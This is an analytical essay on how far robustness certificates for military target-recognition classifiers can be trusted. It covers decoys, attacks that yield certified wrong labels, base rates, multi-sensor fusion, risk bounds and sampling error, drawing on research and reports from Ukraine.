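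Retraining does not guarantee robustness either, even to changes that engineers can describe exactly. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) checked image classifiers against rotation, blurring, lightening and other changes by testing one setting from each group of settings that produce the same image. Retraining on the failures removed at most 60.2% of them.

Retraining also changes the network's weights, so engineers have to compute every certificate again. At their CIFAR-10 speeds for rotations of ±10°, the older tool, DeepG, would take about 89 days to recheck a test set as large as MSTAR's 3,203 chips, and Super-DeepG would take less than seven hours.

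## Decoys and certificates for wrong answers

When an opponent paints a real truck or fits it with reflectors, the truck can be compared with how it looked before, and a certificate can show whether a change of a given size would have altered the classifier's answer. A decoy such as an inflatable rocket launcher has no earlier appearance to compare with, and the camera records it accurately.

The classifier may also be working well when it misidentifies a decoy. It receives an image with the shape, color and shadow of a launcher and returns "launcher". That label fits the image, but the object is an inflatable decoy, so the declaration is a misidentification. A certificate around the image then proves that the system would repeat the wrong declaration even if sensor noise changed every pixel slightly.

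If a decoy and a launcher produce identical images, a program computes the same results from both, including the label and the certified radius, so a larger radius does not help tell them apart.

Few decoys are that good, because builders have to copy a different property for each sensor. Shape and paint may be enough for a visible-light camera. A thermal decoy needs a warm engine. If its surface loses 25 watts per square meter for each degree above the air temperature, keeping two square meters 10 °C warmer than the air takes 500 watts, which a small generator can supply. Plain fabric returns little radar energy, so a radar decoy needs metal. At MSTAR's frequency, a corner reflector with 30-centimeter sides, facing the radar, returns about as much energy as a metal sphere 6.6 meters across. It is therefore easy to make a decoy bright on radar, but much harder to place reflectors so that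 they match a launcher's own scatterers from every direction.

### A certificate can belong to a wrong label

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) state as a theorem that a certificate of size ε may belong to a correct or an incorrect label. The existence of a certificate alone therefore does not show whether anyone has attacked the input. They recommend describing the certified radius as a bound on the distance to the "nearest class changing example" rather than to the nearest adversarial example. For a decoy labeled "launcher", the nearest image with a different label might be correctly classified.

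Their example is a classifier that ignores its input. It returns the same class with a probability of 0.75 for every image, at random. Under randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5, the formula gives every image a certified radius of

0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.34.

If a classifier always answers "launcher", a photograph of an empty field gets the same certificate as a photograph of a launcher. On a test set with ten equally common classes, this classifier would be right 10% of the time.

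The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of local robustness, so it is hard to dispute, but certificates may still be informative in particular conditions. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within ε. They also allow that attacked images may tend to have smaller radii, though they call this only a heuristic. Neither point helps much with decoys, because a decoy's builder does not start from an image or have to stay within ε, and a good decoy need not lie near a class boundary.

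A missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack, because even the best certified networks leave many unaltered photographs without one. Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information, but this seems to overstate what a missing certificate shows.

### Large radii around mislabeled images

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) shows how to build images that are mislabeled but have large certified radii. Requiring a large radius would filter out most mislabeled images if their radii were usually small, but it would not filter out these.

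The Shadow Attack starts with an ordinary photograph and a wrong class. Against randomized smoothing, it makes 400 noisy copies of the image and adjusts the pixels over 300 steps so that the network assigns the wrong class to more of the copies. Since the certified radius grows with the winning label's share of the copies, the adjustments that change the label also enlarge the certificate. The attack penalizes changes that are abrupt, strongly colored or large on average, so the result tends to look like soft shading. It sets no fixed limit on the size of the change.

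| Test images | σ | Average radius, unaltered images | Average radius, attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that their attack images had larger radii on average than unaltered images across the various settings, but on ImageNet this is true only at σ = 0.25, and only by a small margin. They tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to save computation, which may explain part of the shortfall. Even so, a filter strict enough to reject most of the attack images at σ = 0.5 would also reject many unaltered ones.

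The attack also worked on CIFAR-10 networks certified with interval bounds. At 8/255, a group of eight large networks was correct and certified on an average of 29% of unaltered images, and wrong and certified on 33% of attack images. At 2/255, the figures were 46% and 50%. (The paper's text gives "roughly 15%" for the attack at 2/255, which does not match its own table.)

These certificates are true, unlike the false ones that Tobler and colleagues obtained from a faulty program. Every image within the stated radius gets the same wrong label, and the original photograph lies outside that radius.

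A simple edit can sometimes produce a certified wrong answer without an optimized pattern. Removing all the color from one ImageNet photograph made a smoothed classifier mislabel it with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original.

Ghiasi and colleagues worked on digital images and had full access to the networks. A decoy builder who can't edit the image or access the network can still get a similar result, because a convincing model launcher looks like a typical launcher, and typical images probably lie well inside their class's region. An opponent who obtained the classifier could photograph several prototypes and build the one with the largest certified radius. Certificates have already helped digital attackers. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), an attack guided by certified radii produced norm-minimizing adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks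 and reduced the median size of the change to the image by more than 10%.

### When robustness hides a real difference

A classifier that gives the same answer for a larger set of images has to ignore more differences between them, possibly including the ones that distinguish a launcher from a dummy. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem excessive invariance and demonstrates it on handwritten digits.

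Researchers altered images of digits until people read them as different digits, while keeping the change to each pixel within a limit. They tested a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On 100 digits that a program had altered within that limit, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, but matched the labels people gave to the altered images only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the original label was no longer right for many of these images.

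An undefended network did better on this test than five networks designed for robustness. Among digits that a program had changed enough, at the 0.4 limit, for people to read them differently, the undefended network agreed with people on 51%, while the other five agreed on 8% to 27%. The test went beyond the limits that some of those five were designed for. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not bring robust networks up to the undefended network's level.

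A radius of 0.4 is far larger than any radius certified on photographs with useful accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues used digits because no other vision task had networks robust at such large radii. But they point out that small objects can cause the same problem at a small ℓ2 radius, since changing a few pixels is enough to hide or replace the object.

Target chips often show small objects. Suppose a dummy launcher's thermal image matches a real launcher's except in nine pixels over the engine, where the dummy is 5 °C cooler. On the 30 °C scale, the distance between the two images is

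(5/30) × √9 = 0.5.

A classifier certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on the real launcher's image must label every image within that radius "launcher". If the dummy's image is within that radius, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

A better measure of distance would be hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the whole classification problem. With such a distance, engineers could build a perfect classifier by storing one labeled image per class and giving every new image the label of the nearest stored image. Tramèr and colleagues assume that each image has one true label. This assumption fails for a launcher and a perfect decoy, because the same image can come from either object.

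### One hundred launchers and one hundred decoys

The chance that a declared launcher is real also depends on how many decoys there are. Suppose an area contains 100 launchers and 100 decoys, and the classifier declares 95% of the launchers and 80% of the decoys to be launchers. It makes 95 + 80 = 175 declarations, and the share that are right is

95 / 175 ≈ 54%.

The certified radii do not enter the calculation. The share is 54% whether every image has a radius of 0.01 or 10.

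With 300 decoys instead of 100, only 28% of the declared launchers would be real. For 90% to be real with equal numbers of launchers and decoys, the classifier would have to mistake only about 10% of the decoys for launchers, instead of 80%.

Equal numbers of decoys and real targets are plausible, at least in the air. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that half of the drones in swarms Russia launched at Ukraine were unarmed decoys.

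The system could count only declarations with a certificate, but this helps only if decoys fail the check more often than real launchers do. If 60% of the real launchers and 60% of the decoys declared as launchers pass, real launchers still make up 54% of the counted declarations. If only 40% of the decoys pass, that share rises to 64%. The share could also fall, because an army tends to hide its launchers under nets and leave its decoys in plain view. If 40% of the launchers and 60% of the decoys pass, it drops to 44%.

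### Decoys in Ukraine

There is good evidence that both sides in Ukraine use decoys. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) summarizes an investigation in which Telegraph journalists found inflatable aircraft, tanks and missile launchers for sale on Chinese and Russian websites. Some of the aircraft cost a few hundred dollars. Russia has imported at least 10 billion rubles' worth of Chinese goods under the customs code that decoy makers use, but the code also covers sports and tourism equipment, so the number of decoys is unknown. Ukraine makes its own dummy artillery and armored vehicles from wood and other cheap materials.

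There is also evidence of decoys aimed at people. A Ukrainian brigade found a dummy of a Russian mobile launcher called the Kozerog, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*. The brigade says that Russian troops leave such dummies visible near well-hidden real weapons. When the real weapon fires, drone operators search the area and may find the dummy first. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* that a Russian strike destroyed a fake Ukrainian F-16. That decoy evidently worked, but the report does not establish whether software helped choose the target.

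In November 2026, a Telegram channel published footage of mannequins in military gear beside roads in occupied Ukraine, arranged to look like Russian air defense teams. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) quotes the channel's analysts, who call this "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones". The link to AI is mostly inference, because the footage doesn't show why the mannequins were put there, and they may fool a human operator just as well.

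Maurin, who fought in Ukraine, argues that deception should now target automated classification as well as commanders. He founded a company that develops decoys, which gives him a reason to promote the idea, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". None of these reports documents recognition software declaring a decoy to be a target, so the 80% in the launcher example is an assumption. It is a fairly reasonable one for software whose training images included no decoys, since nothing would have taught it to tell decoys from targets.

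### Adding sensors

A decoy that fools one sensor may not fool another, so the obvious response is to combine sensors. For example, an inflatable decoy with no heater can look like a real target in visible light but cold in infrared.

Suppose the system in the launcher example adds a thermal classifier and declares a launcher only if both classifiers do. The thermal classifier accepts 95% of launchers but only 30% of unheated decoys. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, about 90 launchers and 24 decoys pass both. The share of declared launchers that are real then rises from 54% to 79%, but the system misses about five more launchers.

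The builder can respond by adding heaters. If the thermal classifier then accepts 80% of the decoys, 64 of them pass both tests and the share drops to 59%. Adding a radar classifier with the same 95% and 80% rates raises it only to 63%. These figures are probably optimistic, because a carefully made decoy that fools one classifier is more likely to fool the others.

Manufacturers already sell decoys for several sensors. According to Militarnyi, the Chinese company Gauss advertises models that copy the thermal and radio-frequency signatures of real equipment, and inflatable hangars with thermal signatures that suggest something is inside. *Mockingbird vs. Russian Intelligence* (Safronov, 2026) describes a transmitter from the Estonian company Clarum Electronic Systems that mimics the signals of a HIMARS rocket launcher. Advertisements are poor evidence of performance, but they show that manufacturers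 are responding to the sensors in use. Radar decoys have a longer record. Maurin describes cheap Russian drones that carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly back toward its source, so that a foam or wooden drone resembles an armed one. These drones deceive air defense radars, which is easier than matching a detailed radar image.

Defense Express describes a decoy that would pass every sensor test. Russian troops disguised a damaged tank to look like the one that had fired on Ukrainian positions, while the working tank sat in a better-hidden shelter nearby. The damaged tank has a tank's shape and radar return, so a classifier that labels it "tank" is right, yet the deception may still succeed.

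### Watching over time

Taking twenty pictures of the same decoy reduces the effect of sensor noise, but every picture shows the same convincing object. If the classifier labels it "launcher" in all twenty, that is no better evidence that the object is a launcher than a few clear pictures would be.

Movement is more informative because an inflatable cannot drive away. Suppose 60% of real launchers move during a day and no decoy does. In the launcher example, a system that declares only objects it has seen move would declare no decoys, but it would declare 57 launchers instead of 95. The others stay parked, perhaps under cover, so movement does not distinguish them from decoys. Waiting for launchers to move also gives them a chance to get away. An opponent can tow a decoy to a new position at night, and a system that only compares daily images might then declare it a launcher.

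The Kozerog dummy exploits another behavioral clue, gunfire. Operators can infer from gunfire that a real weapon is nearby, but the dummy gives them a wrong place to look. They need a precise location for the shot, rather than a better classifier, to link it to a particular vehicle.

Militarnyi notes that decoys force Ukraine to verify targets further before using scarce precision weapons. That extra work can make a decoy worth its price even if the final check exposes it.

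### Proofs about known decoys

Engineers can photograph captured decoys and train the classifier to recognize "decoy" as a separate class. Maurin also hypothesizes that a system trained on confirmed examples would label known decoys correctly, so a new design would be effective mainly when it first appears.

If a classifier has a decoy class, a certificate could cover specific improvements to a known decoy. Adding a heater fits the same one-number formula as engine heat in a real truck, so a proof could establish that the label remains "decoy" for any heater setting up to 10 °C. The proof would not cover a heater in another place or an inflatable from another factory. The certified radii must also shrink as a decoy's image gets closer to a launcher's, because the radii around the two images must add up to less than the distance between them.

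A system with separate visible, thermal and radar classifiers can offer a broader guarantee. If it declares a launcher only when all three agree, a decoy that the radar classifier rejects cannot cause a false declaration, however its paint or heaters change the other two images. This resembles a patch certificate, with a whole sensor in place of the patch. The rule also makes real launchers easier to hide, since a crew can do so by spoiling just one sensor's view, for example with a thermal cover. Requiring two votes out of three is a compromise, because a decoy must then fool two classifiers and a crew must spoil two views.

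Either rule depends on which sensors the opponent's decoys can fool. A certificate could help establish this by proving that the radar classifier still rejects a known inflatable decoy after its builder adds reflectors up to a stated size. Such a proof looks practical for one reflector, but a convincing radar decoy would probably need several.

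## From certified accuracy to the probability of misidentification

A proof that a radar classifier keeps rejecting one inflatable decoy covers only that situation. An armed force also needs to know how often the system will misidentify objects across everything it meets: undisguised vehicles, tampered images, nets, patches and decoys. Certified accuracy usually contributes only a small part of that rate.

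### Risk as a weighted sum

Divide all encounters into conditions, where an encounter is one object whose chip reaches the classifier. Let *w* be the share of encounters that fall in a condition and *e* the share of those that the system misidentifies. The overall risk is the sum over conditions

R = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

with weights that add up to 1.

A certificate limits the error rate only when an opponent alters images by no more than ε. Mangal and colleagues proved that the expected error rate is then at most 1 minus the certified accuracy. When the opponent isn't trying to deceive the classifier, engineers can use the ordinary test error. Where they have neither a proof nor a test, the only safe upper limit is 100%.

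Suppose 70% of encounters involve no deception and the classifier is 95% accurate on them. Another 5% involve a norm-bounded attack, against which certified accuracy is 60%. The remaining 25% involve reflectors, nets, decoys or anything else that no certificate covers.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Highest possible error rate | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 70% | 5% | 3.5 points |
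| Norm-bounded attack | 5% | 40% | 2.0 points |
| Other deception | 25% | 100% | 25.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 30.5% |

Raising certified accuracy from 60% to 90% would be a large advance by the standards of published results, but it would lower the upper bound on the probability of misidentification only to 29%. Even perfect certified accuracy would leave the bound at 28.5%.

The ceiling is not an estimate of the risk, because the certificate doesn't indicate how often the other deceptions fool the classifier. The total risk is at most 10.5% if they succeed 20% of the time and at most 25.5% if they succeed 80% of the time, and the certificate is equally valid in both cases.

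Covering more kinds of deception lowers the ceiling faster than improving the norm certificate does. If 10 of the 25 points come from single patches of a known maximum size, a patch certificate with 60% certified accuracy against them reduces their contribution to 4 points and the ceiling to 24.5%.

The weights are harder to defend than the error rates because an opponent chooses the deception that works, whereas fog is no more common when a classifier handles it badly. If the opponent responds to a strong certificate by giving up norm-bounded attacks and building more decoys, the 5% moves to the last row and the ceiling rises to 33.5%. For target recognition, it seems more honest to publish the error limit for each condition and let users try their own weights than to publish a single total.

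### Errors with different consequences

Mistaking a T-62 for a T-72 may change little, but mistaking a civilian bus for a missile launcher may get everyone on board killed. To reflect this, let C(j, k) be the loss from declaring an object of class *j* to be class *k*, with zero loss for correct answers. In each condition, we replace the error rate *e* with the expected loss, the sum of P(j, k) × C(j, k) over all pairs of classes. P(j, k) is the probability that an encounter in that condition involves an object of class *j* that the system declares to be class *k*.

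Suppose two classifiers each make 20 errors on 1,000 objects. One confuses two kinds of tank 20 times. The other does so 18 times and twice mistakes a bus for a launcher. If errors are weighted by severity, with 1 for a tank error and 1,000 for a bus error, the totals are 20 and 2,018, though both classifiers are 98% accurate. The weights are moral and legal judgments, and testing the classifier cannot determine them.

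An ordinary certificate rules out every change of label, including harmless ones. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) introduced certificates that rule out only chosen misclassifications. Bound propagation already computes a separate margin against each rival class. To certify that no small change to an image of a bus can get it labeled "launcher", it is enough to show that the margin of "bus" over "launcher" stays positive, whatever the margin over "truck".

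Zhang and Evans also trained networks with an extra penalty for loose bounds on the chosen confusions. They compared these networks with one trained for robustness against all confusions, using CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255:

| Confusion to prevent | Not certified, general training | Not certified, targeted training |
|---|---|---|
| Frog to bird | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| Cat to airplane | 9.3% | 2.6% |
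| Any other class to ship | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| Any vehicle to any animal | 12.1% | 8.0% |

Ordinary error fell too, from 31.8% to between 24.8% and 28.6%. The ship row is the closest equivalent to preventing any object from being misclassified as a launcher. Zhang and Evans warn that their method works only for toy models and simple norms.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger networks. Their radius for one chosen wrong class *j* is

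R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pj)),

where pj is the share of noisy copies that the network labels *j*. This is the usual smoothing formula with the chosen class in place of the most common rival. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the noisy copies of a bus chip come out as "bus" 80% of the time, "truck" 15% and "launcher" 1%. The ordinary radius, set by "truck", is about 0.47. The radius for "launcher" is about 0.79. Between those distances an opponent may be able to turn the bus into a truck, but not into a launcher. Xin and colleagues prove that the radius for a chosen class, or for a chosen group of classes, is never smaller than the ordinary one.

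These radii are measured from an image of a bus that the classifier labels correctly, but in the field the true class of an image is unknown. When the classifier returns "launcher", it is useful to check whether it would label any image within ε of the received one "bus". If it would not, the received image was not produced by a change of up to ε to an image that the classifier labels "bus". The check does not catch a bus that the classifier would have labeled "launcher" without any change to the image.

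Public radar data are barely adequate for measuring this confusion. MSTAR has no buses or missile launchers, and ATRNet-STAR has no military vehicles. Liu and colleagues combined the two into a 50-class test, on which ten networks scored between 55.2% and 85.2%. But the civilian and military images come from different radars and sites, so a network could separate them by those differences alone. A low rate of civilian-to-military errors on that test would therefore be weak evidence that a network can distinguish a bus from a launcher parked on the same road.

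### Sampling error

All these rates come from a finite set of test images. If a classifier gets a share *p* of *n* independent images right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 95% accuracy on 3,203 chips, the margin of error is 0.8 percentage points. Researchers often measure certified accuracy on fewer images because certification is slow. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically certify smoothing on 1% of ImageNet's validation images, or 500 images. A certified accuracy of 60% on 500 images has a margin of error of 4.3 points. In the worked case, a 4.3-point change in a condition with a 5% weight shifts the ceiling by only 0.2 points.

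Sampling error matters much more for rare, serious confusions. If a classifier makes no errors of a given kind in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. To show that it mislabels fewer than one bus in 1,000 as a launcher, engineers need about 3,000 bus images with no such errors. The larger MSTAR test set averages about 320 chips per class, so even an error-free result would show only that the rate of a given confusion is below about 0.9%.

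Even these limits are too optimistic, because the images are not independent. Shaya points out that radar chips of the same vehicle from neighboring directions are near-duplicates. The 3,203 MSTAR chips show only 14 physical vehicles, or about 229 chips each. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of chips per vehicle and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same vehicle. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,203 chips are equivalent to about 135 independent ones, and the margin on 95% accuracy grows from 0.8 points to 3.7. This value of ρ is a guess, and it can't be estimated from MSTAR for the eight classes with only one vehicle each.

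### Standard and extended operating conditions

No correction for sample size helps when the field differs from the test site. Radar researchers distinguish standard operating conditions, in which training and test images come from similar circumstances, from extended operating conditions, in which something important changes. Liu and colleagues tested ten networks on ATRNet-STAR's 40 vehicle types, where guessing would score 2.5%:

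| Training images | Test images | Accuracy of the ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random 70% of all images | The other 30% | 76.4–96.4% |
| X band | Ku band (a higher radar frequency) | 60.9–89.2% |
| One polarization | Three other polarizations | 49.0–84.6% |
| Depression angle of 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 21.8–43.1% |
| Simple scenes | City, factory and woodland | 12.9–33.6% |
| Vehicle headings of 0–60° | All other headings | 14.9–29.0% |

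Changing the radar band reduces the best networks' accuracy relatively little, but changing the angle or scene reduces every network's accuracy severely. Much of this doesn't show up in results on MSTAR. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found that published methods averaged 98.15% accuracy on MSTAR at a depression angle of 30° and 76.32% at 45°. Li and colleagues note that MSTAR results also don't normally reveal a network's overfitting to clutter.

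Pretraining on more radar images has not solved the problem either. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 16.8% in new scenes, compared with 22.8% for a network pretrained on photographs. SARATR-X also relied more on the background. With the vehicle blanked out, it still classified 79.2% of MSTAR chips correctly, about six points more than the other network.

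If half of the undeceived encounters in the worked case occur in unfamiliar scenes, where the classifier's accuracy is 33.6%, the best result in the table, their contribution rises from 1.75 points to about 23. This raises the ceiling from 30.5% to about 52%. Certified accuracy would also fall in those scenes, because it cannot exceed ordinary accuracy on the same images.

Shaya also found that networks can do worse on vehicle types with no training images at a given angle when other types do have images at that angle. The networks trained on 30 vehicle types at two depression angles and on ten more types at only one of them. With a 45° gap between the angles, accuracy on the ten types at the angle they lacked was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. The networks labeled 89.5% of the ten types' chips at that angle as one of the other 30 types, apparently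 because they had learned to associate the angle with those types. An army is likely to have more images of its own vehicles than of an opponent's, so this could well cause enemy vehicles to be identified as friendly, or the reverse. Shaya suggests a simple safeguard. The viewing angle is always known, so the system can pass a chip to an analyst whenever the library has no images from a nearby angle for one of the candidate types.

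A classifier's confidence is a poor warning of such failures. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental US Air Force program that received images of a single missile from an oblique angle, then images of several missiles from almost directly above. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, it was right about 25% of the time and confident that it was right 90% of the time. Military Times dates the episode to 2021. Simpson gave no sample size, so the figures are rough. A certificate might not have revealed the problem either, since a wrong label can have a large certified radius.

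### Repeated looks

A drone or aircraft often sees the same object more than once, and a system can take a majority vote over its answers. If each look has a 10% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of three looks are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

If the errors share a cause, such as a net over the vehicle, all three looks fail together and the error stays at 10%.

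In most real cases, errors across repeated looks at the same object are probably partly correlated. Suppose a shared cause makes the classifier wrong on every look for 5% of objects, and independent errors raise the error rate of a single look to 10%. A majority vote over three looks then has an error rate of about 5.8%, and more looks cannot bring it below 5%. Three consecutive video frames are close to a single look, while passes on different days and from different directions come closer to independence.

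An opponent can plan for several looks by arranging reflectors to work from many directions. In simulations by Lemeire and colleagues, eight reflectors arranged this way caused errors on 82.2% of chips. When most looks are wrong, voting makes errors more likely. Three independent looks with that error rate would include at least two wrong ones 92% of the time, though the wrong looks might not all give the same label.

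Voting across looks raises certified accuracy only slightly. If at least two of three looks are correct and certified, changing each image by up to ε cannot overturn the majority. If each look has 60% certified accuracy and the looks are fully independent, this happens 64.8% of the time, a gain of 4.8 points.

### Errors before classification

The weighted sum counts only objects whose chips reach the classifier. Suppose an area contains 100 vehicles. The detector finds 90 of them and also passes on 30 chips of rubble and trees. The classifier labels 95% of those 90 vehicles correctly, but it can only choose from a fixed list of vehicle types, so it labels all 30 chips of rubble and trees as vehicles. On average, 34.5 of its 120 declarations are wrong, an error rate of 29% even without decoys. The ten vehicles that the detector missed don't count as misidentifications.

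Detectors also perform worse outside their training conditions. Liu and colleagues scored six detectors on whether they both located each vehicle and identified its type. The best average precision was 95.5% under standard conditions and 37.2% in new scenes. These scores can't be used directly in the sum because average precision is not a probability and doesn't separate missed vehicles from misidentified ones.

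A "no target" class would let the classifier reject rubble, and a certificate could cover those rejections too. But certified accuracy on a test set of well-centered vehicles gives no information about how the classifier handles rubble.

### Estimates from operational profiles

Dividing encounters into three conditions is crude. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, a paper with two co-authors from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, apply the same sum to thousands of small regions of the space of possible images. The weights come from the operational profile, a probability distribution that describes which inputs the system will meet in use. Their method has four steps:

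1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that every image in a cell should have the same true label.
2. Estimate from a data set how likely the next input is to fall in each cell.
3. Estimate each cell's error rate by running the classifier on random points in it. If the cell contains no labeled data, take the classifier's own majority answer there as the true label. If it contains data with conflicting labels, set its error rate to 100%.
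4. Multiply each cell's probability by its error rate and add up the products.

On a simple problem with points in a square, the method used 62,500 cells and gave an error probability of 0.49%, compared with 1.8% on the test set. The paper reports a 97.5% upper limit that also rounds to 0.49%. This limit looks too tight, because the paper's formula gives about 0.9% with the listed variance. The reported limit could be right if the variance column actually holds standard deviations.

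Image space has too many dimensions to cover completely with cells. For CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues used a network to compress each photograph to 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells, and tested only the 23,000 most probable ones. The estimated error was 23.4%, compared with 8.5% on the test set. They left out the variance, so the estimate has no confidence limit.

A certificate can replace the random sampling in step 3. If a proof covers part of a cell and the label is right, the classifier can err only in the rest of the cell. In many dimensions, the uncovered part is nearly the whole cell even when the proof covers almost its full width. For example, if a proof for a 32×32 chip covers an ℓ∞ region 99% as wide as the cell, the region fills only 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or about 0.003%, of the cell's volume. Because the step also assumes that inputs spread evenly within a cell, the upper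 bound on the error rate there would be 99.997%. A proof helps only if it covers the whole cell, or if engineers know that real inputs cluster near its center.

Zhao and colleagues state six assumptions openly, and several of them fail against an opponent:

- *The data represent future use.* An opponent can change what the system meets after engineers have collected the data.
- *Each small cell has one true label.* A perfect decoy breaks this assumption, however small the cell.
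- *The classifier beats random guessing in every cell.* A good camouflage pattern may create whole regions where it does worse.
- *Inputs spread evenly within a cell.* An attacker looks for the worst point.

The other two assumptions are that the data are enough to determine how small the cells must be, and that all the estimates are independent. Zhao and colleagues doubt that any equally rigorous method could work with weaker assumptions. They may be right, and the method still looks useful for the part of the risk that doesn't involve deception, where engineers can measure how often each type of weather, road and vehicle occurs.

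A companion paper, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), argues that testers who ignore the operational profile are likely to waste effort on adversarial examples that almost never occur in use. This is good advice for a factory camera, but in war an enemy may put a pattern that has never occurred before on 500 trucks next month because it fools the classifier.

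### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is a looser standard than local robustness. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it as the probability that the label stays the same under a random change to the image, drawn from a stated distribution and limited to a given distance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the aim as robustness to most changes rather than all.

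Zhao argues that estimating the probability of error suits safety better than worst-case analysis does, because a safe system needs an acceptably low failure rate, not zero failures. The argument is convincing for sensor noise. A network that mislabels one in a billion noisy copies of an input gets no worst-case certificate, yet the noise will almost never cause an error.

The result depends heavily on the distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that nearly everyone assumes a known distribution, usually Gaussian or uniform, when the real one is rarely known. They trained a small network to find a damaging distribution, built from a mixture of Gaussians, and compared it with ordinary noise and with attacks. For one CIFAR-10 network and an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, the share of labels that stayed correct was:

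| Source of the changes | Labels that stayed correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 97.2% |
| Learned distribution | 76.3% |
| Strong suite of attacks | 0.0% |

The network and the size limit are the same in every row. Someone could truthfully advertise this network as 97% robust even though an opponent with access to the digital image could defeat it every time.

The estimate that Wang and colleagues call conservative is not a guaranteed minimum. They prove that a distribution allowed to adapt to each image can lower accuracy at least as much as one that ignores the image. Yet in their experiments with seven Gaussians, the search that adapted to the image left 84.2% of labels correct, while the search that ignored it left 73.3%. The adaptive search therefore overestimated the minimum accuracy by at least 10.9 points. They also prove that with no restriction on the distribution, the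 minimum equals worst-case robustness, because the distribution can put all its probability on a single adversarial example, much as a deliberate opponent would.

*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) also objects that existing robustness measures often disagree fundamentally and that probabilistic ones overestimate robustness. It proposes computable upper and lower bounds on robustness for the next unseen input. These bounds are more useful than a measure of robustness around a test image, but they still require the next input to come from the same population as the test set.

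Even a correct probability per image has to be converted into an error rate for the whole system. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the system, including its backups and human oversight, and treats the conversion from model to system as an open research problem. If a classifier misidentifies one bus in 1,000 as a launcher, a drone that photographs 50 buses a day will report a false launcher about once every 20 days. A fleet that photographs 10,000 buses a day will report about ten false launchers a day, and the analysts who check them may come to expect mistakes or stop checking carefully.

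## What a certificate is worth as test evidence

Before an armed force fields a target classifier, testers have to report how far its users can rely on it. Researchers disagree about how much a certificate should count in that report. Mangal and colleagues argue that certification is worthwhile for machine learning in general, though they admit that few organizations have adopted it and that its practical effect remains unclear. Their case has three main premises:

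- Robustness to small, norm-bounded changes is a minimum requirement for any classifier used where security matters.
- It is also a basis for robustness to other kinds of change.
- Certification ends the cycle in which researchers defend a network against known attacks and someone then invents a new one.

### Norm robustness as a minimum requirement

A change too small for a person to notice doesn't alter what an image shows. If such a change alters a network's answer, the network must be relying on something unrelated to the object. Mangal and colleagues compare this to a network that calls a cat a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball.

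The argument works well for changes that the sensor itself produces. Suppose a radar's calibration drifts by 0.47 dB, which is 2/255 on the 60 dB scale used earlier. If a uniform shift of that size makes the classifier label a T-72 as a truck, the classifier has a defect that testers should look for, whether or not an enemy is involved.

Requiring a certificate for every image is too strict a pass mark. The best ReLU network at 2/255 was certified on 65.1% of CIFAR-10 images, so it would fail. The rule would also penalize a network for images on which it is robust but the certifier could not complete a proof.

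Passing also proves less than the tennis ball example suggests. A network that recognizes a T-72 by the grass around it may give the same label after every small change to the chip. Mangal and colleagues claim only that robustness is necessary for sound reasoning, not that it is sufficient.

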